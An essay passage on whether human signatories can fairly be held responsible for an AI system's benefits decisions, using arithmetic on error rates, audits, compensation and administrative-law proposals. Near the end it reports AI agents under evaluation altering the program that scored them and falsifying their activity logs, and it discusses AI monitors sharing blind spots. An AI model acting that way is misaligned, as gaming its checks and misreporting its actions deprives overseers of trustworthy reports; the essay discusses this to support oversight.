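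Lind seems fairly entangled with the refusal, because she approved it and her name is on the letter. She probably owes the claimant a reply whatever her contract says. But Goetze measures entanglement partly by how much a connection matters to a person's identity, which works better for parents than for officials. It would be strange if an official who lived for her job owed claimants more than a bored colleague who had signed the same letters. What each official did and could have done seems a better guide to what she owes.

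An employer who pays for an employee's mistake is doing something different from Alex. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, in many countries the delivery company has to compensate the cyclist, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Nobody has to think badly of the managers. The company profits from the deliveries, and it can insure itself against accidents.

An insurer can pay the cyclist's medical bills, but it can't apologise on Alex's behalf. Neither the father nor the company accepts *punishment* for what somebody else did. Courts don't send a blameless father to prison for his daughter's robbery, and a company that has to pay compensation hasn't been convicted of a crime. Champagne and Tonkens mention parents in support of their proposal, but a parent's apology is much closer to what Kiener has in mind.

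Employers pay for employees' mistakes because the employees are doing the employer's work. Signatories can instead end up paying for the organisation's mistakes. Subpostmasters who repaid false shortfalls reported by Horizon were paying for the failures of a system that the Post Office had chosen, and it would be hard to justify this on the grounds that they had signed a contract.

### Blame for accepting the job

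A man who is too drunk to steer and runs somebody over can't excuse himself by saying he had no control of the car. He is to blame because he chose to get drunk when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this way of basing blame for an act on an earlier choice *tracing*. A signatory might similarly be at fault for accepting a post she knew she couldn't perform, even if she could do nothing about any particular decision. This would partly answer Kiener's objection, because the agreement itself would be the fault.

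Suppose that the agency offers Lind a new post in which she signs all the system's refusals, about 400 a day.

*The agency tells her the limits.* Lind learns that the software can't read letters, that about one refusal in fifty is wrong, and that she will have a minute to check each refusal. She takes the job for the extra pay. Tracing works best here, because she can expect to sign about eight wrongful refusals a day and she knows that claimants will think somebody has checked them. She would have a better defence if she had taken the job to get the letters into the system and were making progress. However, under tracing she is to blame for accepting the job, and she would be just as much to blame for that if nobody happened to lose a flat.

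Suppose a manager misleads Lind by telling her that the system reads all correspondence and that the agency has tested it. If she had no reason to doubt him, she did nothing wrong by agreeing to answer for the system, and the blame goes to the manager. But if a claimant later sends her a letter that the system has ignored, she can no longer rely on what the manager told her, and continuing to sign as before is a new choice. Abarca also relied on an assurance, but he was an expert and the assurance came with caveats.

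*The agency will dismiss her if she refuses.* If someone forced her to sign, Champagne and Tonkens would hold that person responsible, but it isn't always clear whether the threat of losing a job counts as force. A general who turns down a command can probably retire comfortably, but Lind has rent to pay, and the job she applied for didn't involve signing 400 refusals a day. How good her excuse is depends on what she would lose and on what the system does to claimants. Fear of dismissal might excuse her for approving late payments, but it is a weaker excuse for approving refusals that she knows will make people homeless. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that soldiers could formally record that they are unwilling to use a weapon. Lind could e-mail a similar statement to the director, which would at least show later who had insisted.

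Tracing also requires foresight. If the supplier later changes the model and it fails in a new way, accepting the post can't make a signatory blameworthy for that failure, unless she should have asked whether the model would change.

Even where tracing shows that the signatory was at fault, it should not stop with her. The director created a job that nobody could do properly, which is usually a worse fault than accepting it. Baum and colleagues hold that if a system can't be properly overseen, the right response is to put off using it.

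### Does consent make punishment fair?

People do agree to bear costs for things that aren't their fault, often for pay. Whether that is fair to a signatory depends on what she could lose.

The duty to pay *compensation* is the easiest to justify. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend can't, even though she did nothing wrong. This is fair if she knew how much she might have to pay. A signatory could accept a similar risk if the contract set a limit and her pay or insurance covered it. Without a limit, a benefits official could hardly afford to compensate everyone who lost a home because of a wrong decision. The agency saves money by using the software, so it is normally the better party to pay.

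*Dismissal* can also be fair without fault, at least for people in senior posts. Football clubs sack managers after a run of defeats, even when injuries caused the defeats, and the managers are usually well paid for the risk. A minister can reasonably accept a post on the understanding that she will resign if a system fails badly. Dismissal without fault would be much less fair to Lind, whose salary doesn't compensate her for the risk. If the agency dismissed her for misconduct, it would also be claiming she had done something wrong, which might stop her from finding another job.

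Prison is different, because a prison sentence condemns a person for a crime. Suppose a man commits a robbery and his brother, who knows what prison is like, freely offers to serve the sentence in return for generous pay. No court should accept the offer, because the brother didn't commit the robbery. Informed consent and good pay therefore don't justify imprisoning someone. A commander who has taken every reasonable care is in much the same position as the brother, except that she also decided to use the weapon. If that decision was reckless, she deserves punishment for it whether or not she consented.

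### The retribution gap

People who want a wrongdoer to suffer may not be satisfied with money or a resignation. Danaher says there is a *retribution gap* when people want someone punished but nobody deserves it, and he thinks this gap is much harder to close than the others philosophers had discussed. Compensation is useful to a victim whoever pays it, but retribution has to fall on someone who deserves it.

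Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that punishing a commander might not satisfy victims, but say that some fair retribution is better than none. If the commander did nothing wrong, though, punishing her isn't retribution, because agreeing to answer for the machine doesn't make her deserve punishment.

The blog Conscious Entities (2016) asks why people shouldn't just blame the manufacturer anyway, and suggests that scapegoating is a natural counterpart to the strict liability that Danaher accepts for compensation. But a court can order a blameless company to pay without claiming that the company did wrong, whereas convicting a blameless commander falsely declares that she did.

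Some philosophers doubt that the desire for retribution deserves this much respect. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the source of the intuitions behind this desire is a reason to distrust them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks whether people should satisfy their desire to blame someone for harm caused by AI or overcome it. If they should overcome it, nobody needs to volunteer for punishment, and if the desire is legitimate, punishing an innocent volunteer doesn't satisfy it.

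The best remaining argument for the blank cheque is deterrence. The threat of prison might make commanders more careful, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which is often difficult. But an organisation could pay someone to take the risk of prison while other people kept making the decisions. Fining the organisation would put pressure on the people who choose the system without sending anyone innocent to prison.

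### What a signature can create

A signature can't make someone blameworthy for a harm she couldn't have foreseen or prevented, so condemning her for it would still be unfair. It can make her answerable for the harm, or at least settle that she is the one who must respond to questions about it. It can also make her liable to pay, within the limits of a fair contract.

Agreeing to answer for a machine can lead to blame indirectly, by giving a person new duties. Goetze gives the example of someone who takes responsibility for a department's coffee machine. From then on, she has to clean it and buy the filters, and her colleagues can blame her if she doesn't. The British rules for senior managers work in much the same way. The PRA fined Abarca for neglecting duties he had accepted, not simply because TSB's computers failed.

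But she must be able to perform those duties. If Lind's contract requires her to catch every wrongful refusal among 400 a day, she will probably break it on her first morning. The agency could then discipline her for neglecting a duty, and its records would make her look careless, however hard she had worked.

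## A named signatory for a system that decides better than the signatory

Petra Lind can catch some, though not all, of the wrongful refusals among 400 a day, and that is a reason to have her there. That reason disappears if the software decides claims better than she does. Such a *superhuman administrative AI* is so far hypothetical. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", but that doesn't mean any of them outperforms an experienced official. If one did, we could work out much of what a signature could still achieve with simple arithmetic.

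### A million decisions a year

Suppose Lind's agency buys a system that approves or denies a million housing-benefit claims a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Lind signs every decision. If she judged the claims herself, she would get 10 per cent wrong. Her errors are independent of the system's, so she is no more likely to misjudge a claim that the system gets wrong than any other.

The system gets 10,000 claims wrong, and Lind would get 9,000 of those right. She would also get 99,000 of the 990,000 claims that the system gets right wrong. So she and the system would disagree about 108,000 claims, and she would be right about 9,000 of them, or one in twelve.

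If she overruled the system every time she disagreed, she would correct 9,000 errors and introduce 99,000, raising the total from 10,000 to 100,000. Unless she can identify the one in twelve disagreements where she is right, her best policy is to sign everything, which leaves her answerable for 10,000 wrong decisions a year without preventing any of them.

She also has only 7.2 seconds for each claim if she works 2,000 hours a year. More time wouldn't solve the problem, because she errs 10 per cent of the time even when she has as long as she likes. Spending 20 minutes on each claim would take about 167 officials, and if they were all as good as Lind, they would still be right in only one in twelve of their disagreements with the system. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a report on a focus group, one participant predicted that people would not accept making a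 single person accountable for a huge system. The participant saw two alternatives, in which either the supplier pays for the damage or the organisation employs enough staff to oversee the system properly. The second would help only if the extra staff knew something the system doesn't.

"Always sign" also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose half of all claims are valid and the system errs equally often on valid and invalid ones. Lind would then be right about one in twelve of the refusals she disagreed with, so overturning them all would be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal were more than eleven times as bad as a wrongful payment. It may well be that bad for a claimant who would lose his home. But the agency could probably protect him with fewer errors by setting the system to pay doubtful claims.

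The usual signs of careless oversight are misleading in this example. Caputo suggests looking for officials who never override the system, or who approve its decisions faster than anyone could check them. But the official who never overrides it makes the fewest errors possible, while one who overrides it 11 per cent of the time looks conscientious and makes ten times as many.

Perrault, in *The relationship between advanced AI systems and humans in 2075*, describes a doctor in the same position. A diagnosis looks odd to her, but she certifies it because she has seen convincing evidence that the system does better alone than with a doctor's help. Perrault calls such a supervisor a "responsibility sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility that isn't really theirs. The doctor is doing the right thing for her patients, but her signature no longer shows that she agrees with the diagnosis.

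### When overruling the system helps

The example changes a good deal if Lind knows something about where the errors are.

| Situation | What Lind should do | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| She can't tell when she is right | Sign everything | 10,000 |
| She is sure about 100,000 claims, and wrong about only 0.2 per cent of them | Overrule the system on those | 9,200 |
| Half of the system's errors are among 20,000 claims she can identify | Decide those herself | 7,000 |
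| A second system, with independent errors, checks the first | Decide the 19,800 claims they disagree about | 2,080 |
| The second system shares half of the first one's errors | Decide the 10,000 claims they disagree about | 6,000 |

Lind's confidence helps only if she is wrong less often than the system on the claims she feels sure about. If she is wrong about 5 per cent of them, her error rate is half her average but still five times the system's.

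American bail judges can overrule an algorithm's recommendation, and presumably do so when they think they know better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An agency could therefore let its best officials overrule the system, but it would have to identify them by measuring their performance, because most of the others probably think they are among the best.

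Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,600 difficult questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to members of the public. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Independent errors would have produced a figure of around 15 per cent, so questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too. If Lind's errors overlapped with her system's in the same way, she would be right in fewer than one disagreement in twelve.

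Xu and colleagues also tried sending people the questions the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that under such a rule a person may never see the AI's confident errors. The participants were not experts in the subjects, so trained officials might do better, though the AI was also well below the best available.

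The most promising reason to overrule a machine is information it doesn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that an AI-assisted person's performance depends on how much her information overlaps with the AI's. If Lind has read a letter that the system can't read, she may improve on its decision. If she has only read the same file, she may make the decision worse by counting the same evidence twice. For example, she might see a payslip that suggests a refusal, then treat the system's recommendation to refuse as a second reason, even though it is based on the same payslip. In the paper's model, full automation eventually performs better than AI-assisted people if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

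*Clustered* errors are therefore good for the signatory. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 errors are among 20,000 claimants who reported a change by letter. The system is wrong about a quarter of these claims. If Lind decided them herself, with six minutes for each, she would be wrong about 2,000 instead of 5,000. But once she knows about the cluster, it would be better to make the system read letters. The clustering is bad for the claimants, because a second application will probably fail under the same wrong rule as the first.

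*A second AI* can help her find claims worth checking. If both systems err 1 per cent of the time, independently, they disagree about 19,800 claims and are both wrong about only 100. Lind again has six minutes for each disagreement, and if she gets 10 per cent of them wrong, 2,080 errors remain in total. She reduces errors as long as she gets more than half of the disagreements right, though the claims that two good systems disagree about may be unusually hard.

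However, a third system that also erred 1 per cent of the time would settle the disagreements better than Lind, leaving only about 300 errors. In practice, though, systems trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, and Lind would never see a claim that the first two systems got wrong in the same way.

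Deliberate errors are the strongest reason for Lind not to sign everything, because that is the policy a fraudster would want. Suppose someone at the supplier has altered the system to approve 100 claims a year from tenants who don't exist. The error rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, which nobody would notice, and a random sample of 1,000 decisions has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the fraudulent claims.

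The system might also do something like this without a fraudster. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. They argue that a separate system should record what an agent does. That would help Lind, as would an investigator who looked first at the payments somebody could profit from. Investigating is quite different from approving decisions, so the investigator doesn't need to be better than the system at deciding ordinary claims.

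### What a name is good for

The best argument for a named signatory is that she will want the system tested before it goes live. If a test finds a fault, and fixing it reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, 1,000 fewer people receive a wrong decision every year, whereas Lind's signature spares no one. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that organisations record who approved a system, who objected beforehand, and who overrode the objection. An official who expects to be named in the record if she ignores a warning has a good reason to respond to it. But this works only for someone who can delay the launch, so it is a reason to put the director's name on the system, but only a weak reason to put Lind's on the decisions.

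*Citizens also need someone to question.* Caputo distinguishes between understanding a decision and identifying the official or institution responsible for it, and a name makes identification possible even when the decision is hard to understand. A name helps much less if that person can't do anything with the question. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, found that finance workers had no authority over the system's decisions but had to explain them to customers. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should be judged by whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision, as well as by how well an official exercises her judgement. By that test, being able to talk to Lind helps a claimant only if Lind can reopen his case.

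Finally, *an official can be removed*. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI system can't lose its job or professional licence, go to prison, or compensate anyone it harms. Governments control what their offices do partly by replacing the people in charge. If a new minister thinks the benefits system is too harsh, it helps to have an official whose job is to change it and whom he can replace if she refuses.

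Removal can also be misused. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in Trump v. Slaughter, overruled the ninety-year-old precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees this as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what the government does, while weakening its expertise. A minister who can dismiss the signatory at will can dismiss her for refusing to sign. She needs some protection from that, because otherwise the public can learn nothing from her signature except that she wanted to keep her job.

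### What a name can hide

The main objection is that a signature on each decision gives false assurance. A claimant who gets a letter signed by Lind will assume that she considered his case, although she had 7.2 seconds to do so and good reason not to. The signature may also reassure people about a system they would otherwise want to examine more closely, as Ben Green warned about human oversight in general.

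Rosenbacke and colleagues reply to such objections by pointing out that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions. But a judge who signs a ruling has normally heard the case, and a pilot who signs a checklist has gone through it, so the comparison supports a signature by someone who has done the work being signed for.

Signing everything could also create a market in scapegoats. Once the best policy is always to sign, the agency gains nothing from choosing a skilled signatory, and it may prefer one who doesn't ask questions. The post would attract people who care little about their reputation or badly need the money. Nominee directors already do something similar when they lend their names to companies that other people run. The signatory couldn't compensate the victims. If a wrong decision cost a claimant £2,000 on average, the 10,000 errors would cost £20 million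 a year. The agency would only be paying her to take the blame, and her agreement wouldn't make her deserve it.

The arrangement could also shield suppliers and superiors from blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer, describes caseworkers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and something terrible happens, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin thinks that laws can also demand checks nobody could perform, as Lind's contract might.

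The software can protect the signatory too. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 40 per cent more likely in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting to suffer less for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If officials expect the same, the agency can say that a person approved the decision, the person can say that the system recommended it, and neither accepts responsibility to the claimant.

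*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves the freezing of customers' accounts. It argues that under European and Indian data protection law, the organisation remains responsible whatever the reviewer approved, though it notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work. In this example, the real error came before the review, when the agent relied on something it had inferred about the customer, and the book would put the safeguard at that step.

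These objections seem decisive against putting Lind's name on a million decisions, but much weaker against putting the director's name on the system, because she can test it and refuse to use it.

### Signing for the system and its audits

Lind could do something more useful than spend 7.2 seconds on every claim. In the same 2,000 hours a year, she could spend half an hour on each of 4,000 randomly chosen claims, 1,000 a quarter. A typical quarterly sample would include ten errors, from which she could estimate that the system's true error rate was between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. If half of the system's errors were among people who had written letters, she would expect about five such errors in the sample, although only about 20 of its 1,000 claimants had written one. She could then report that pattern to the engineers.

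The director would then sign a statement about the system, for example that it errs in no more than 2 per cent of cases and that the agency has looked for groups who fare worse. She can check such a statement and could be at fault for getting it wrong, which is not the case when she signs a refusal. Signing it would be close to taking the "reasonable steps" that British regulators expect of senior managers in banks.

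The difficulty is knowing the right answers. If Lind checked the sample in the way she usually decides claims, she would mark about 108 decisions as wrong, and only about nine of them would be. She needs a more accurate method. She could phone the claimant, check with the landlord, or have two colleagues decide the case separately. This is feasible when the question is who lives in a flat, but much harder when the question is whether someone is fit to work. Experts may disagree about that, and it is then unclear what an error rate of 1 per cent means.

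*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) distinguishes between tasks where people can check every output mechanically, tasks where they can only audit samples, and decisions that the law requires an answerable person to sign. It also gives a rule for how often to check systems that work through long chains of steps. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, a chain of 13 steps has about an even chance of being entirely right, so anyone who wants at least even odds should check every 13 steps or sooner. At 99 per cent, the limit is 68 steps. More reliable systems therefore need fewer checks, but someone still has to measure how reliable each step is where the system is used.

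AI agents may keep running after the person who set them up has changed jobs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend that every agent have a named owner, a stated purpose, an expiry date and no more permissions than it needs. They cite a rough survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved.

They also think that a review after something goes wrong should judge the decision, not its outcome. An official who disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings should have a defence even if the result was bad. Otherwise, they say, officials will behave like the surgeon who refuses very sick patients to keep his death rate down. A director who feared punishment for every error might keep a worse system, or stay with human officials who make ten times as many errors, because nobody would blame her for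 those.

### Paying without fault

Audits do little for the claimant who has already lost his flat. The simplest remedy is for the agency to compensate him whether or not anyone was careless, then recover the money from the supplier if their contract allows it.

Htin prefers to keep *negligence*, which usually requires a victim to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. He uses the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the housing example, suppose making the system read letters would cost £3 million and prevent 5,000 errors a year at £2,000 each. The precaution would save £10 million a year, so failing to take it is negligent.

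But a claimant would have to discover that the system can't read letters, estimate both figures and persuade a court. If the agency had to pay every victim, it would lose £10 million a year until it fixed the problem, and victims would only have to prove that the decision was wrong.

Htin objects that liability without fault discourages innovation, could stifle developers who release their models openly, and suits products that stay the same better than AI systems that change after release. He proposes making negligence easier to prove instead. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do, and both developers and deployers would have to monitor the system and report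 failures.

That is a reasonable way to treat a software company with thousands of customers, but it doesn't suit the agency. The supplier and the agency could follow every standard while 10,000 people a year received wrong decisions and no compensation. The law also doesn't need to encourage innovation in a benefits office as it does in a software company. The weakness of no-fault compensation is that taxpayers fund it, so managers may come to treat it as an ordinary running cost.

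Perrault suggests regulating AI systems like medicines. Once a regulator had certified a system, it could work without supervision. If the system harmed someone, its maker would be responsible only if the maker had been negligent or dishonest during approval. If the rules required a human monitor, that person would be responsible only for the monitoring. This is fair to the monitor but hard on the victim, who could do little except campaign for the regulator to withdraw approval. Perrault also considers making AI systems legal persons that people can sue, but worries that the systems might become rich and powerful enough to control human society.

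### Explaining and repairing

Another option is to require the official to explain errors and put them right, but to punish her only if she was careless. Baum and colleagues' account of answerability supports this, and they apply it to suppliers too. If the director wrote good instructions and the software failed to carry them out, the supplier must answer for the failure. The director may have to answer too, and each owes the claimant a full account. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay.

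They developed this account for one person who supervises one or more AI agents, and say that it would need more work to cover institutions or several people who share the supervision. A benefits agency is an institution where several people share the supervision. One person wouldn't be enough, because an official who tried to explain 10,000 errors a year would have 12 minutes for each, including the time it took to find out what had happened.

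The agency would need an appeals office, where people are more useful than they are as signatories. Suppose 20,000 people appeal against refusals and the system was wrong about 4,000 of them. An official who is wrong 10 per cent of the time would fix 3,600 of those errors and wrongly overturn 1,600 correct refusals, reducing total errors by 2,000. She does well because the cases that claimants choose to appeal contain far more errors than average, and because claimants can bring information that the system never had.

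This depends on people appealing, and few do. Caputo thinks AI could help by giving each claimant an explanation of the refusal, along with the deadlines and the evidence that would strengthen their case. He recognises that the explanation might have little to do with the real reason for the decision, or might discourage people from appealing. The agency should at least check that the evidence cited in the explanation is in the file.

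An official who can't be punished for errors may take less care to avoid them, so this design works best alongside signed audits, with penalties for neglecting them.

### Proposals from administrative law

Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests supervising capable AI systems similarly. American law requires Congress to give an agency a principle to follow, reserves some important questions for Congress, and makes agencies give their real reasons and listen to the public. Judges who can't tell whether an air-quality rule is scientifically correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. Caputo concludes that an AI could, for instance, do the technical work of setting a safety threshold, while an accountable person might still need to accept or reject the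 result.

His 2026 article turns this into three proposals for American agencies. A *Model and System Dossier* would record what a system does, how well it performs for different groups, who can authorise changes to it, and whether its human reviewers ever use their discretion. An agency would have to update the dossier and give notice after any *material change* to the model, such as one that significantly altered the share of claims it refused. Under *deference to audit*, courts would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had tested its system properly and obtained independent verification, though a claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

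The dossier would have helped Lind's claimant, because his lawyer could have looked up which documents the system reads. It would also let a court limit its remedy to the claims affected by a flaw. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision by a flawed system could overwhelm an agency and harm people whose decisions were correct. A judge who learned about the unread letters could order the agency to reconsider 20,000 claims and leave the other 980,000 alone.

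Deference to audit is the riskiest of the three proposals, since it encourages agencies to seek audits that courts will accept, and these may not be the ones most likely to find faults. Caputo therefore wants closer central review of systems that could do serious harm, and external as well as internal auditors. One external auditor is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. He also wants contracts that let agencies audit a supplier's system and switch suppliers. All of this requires technical staff, and he notes that the federal government is reducing its expert workforce while it adopts AI.

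No single design is enough. The most plausible combination is a director who signs for the system and its audits, an agency that pays for errors without waiting for proof of fault, and an appeals office that can reopen cases. Courts would check the audits. The design in which Lind signs everything should be dropped.

### When a signature is fair

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that responsibility should depend on a person's control, knowledge of the risk, ability to prevent the harm, and assigned duties. This suggests five conditions for someone who signs for a system that decides better than they do.

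1. She signs a claim that she can check, such as the results of an audit, and has the staff, time and access to the supplier's records that she needs to check it.
2. She can refuse to sign or suspend the system without losing her job. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, so the agency should hold a drill.
3. Her approval expires after a fixed period, or earlier if the model changes materially.
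4. She always owes an explanation, but faces a penalty only for neglecting checks that she accepted and could perform.
5. Her name doesn't replace anyone else's. The agency pays for errors, and the public record also shows who chose the system, who overrode any warnings and what the supplier promised.

Lind would fail the first two conditions and could not do much about the rest. The director could meet all five if her minister agreed to the second. That one might be the hardest to obtain, because switching the system off could delay thousands of payments, and going back to human decisions could mean ten times as many errors. She could not refuse in practice without a fallback that the agency had tested.

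The refusal letter would have to change too. It could say that a computer decided the claim, that the director is responsible for the system, and that an official will look at the case if the claimant asks.
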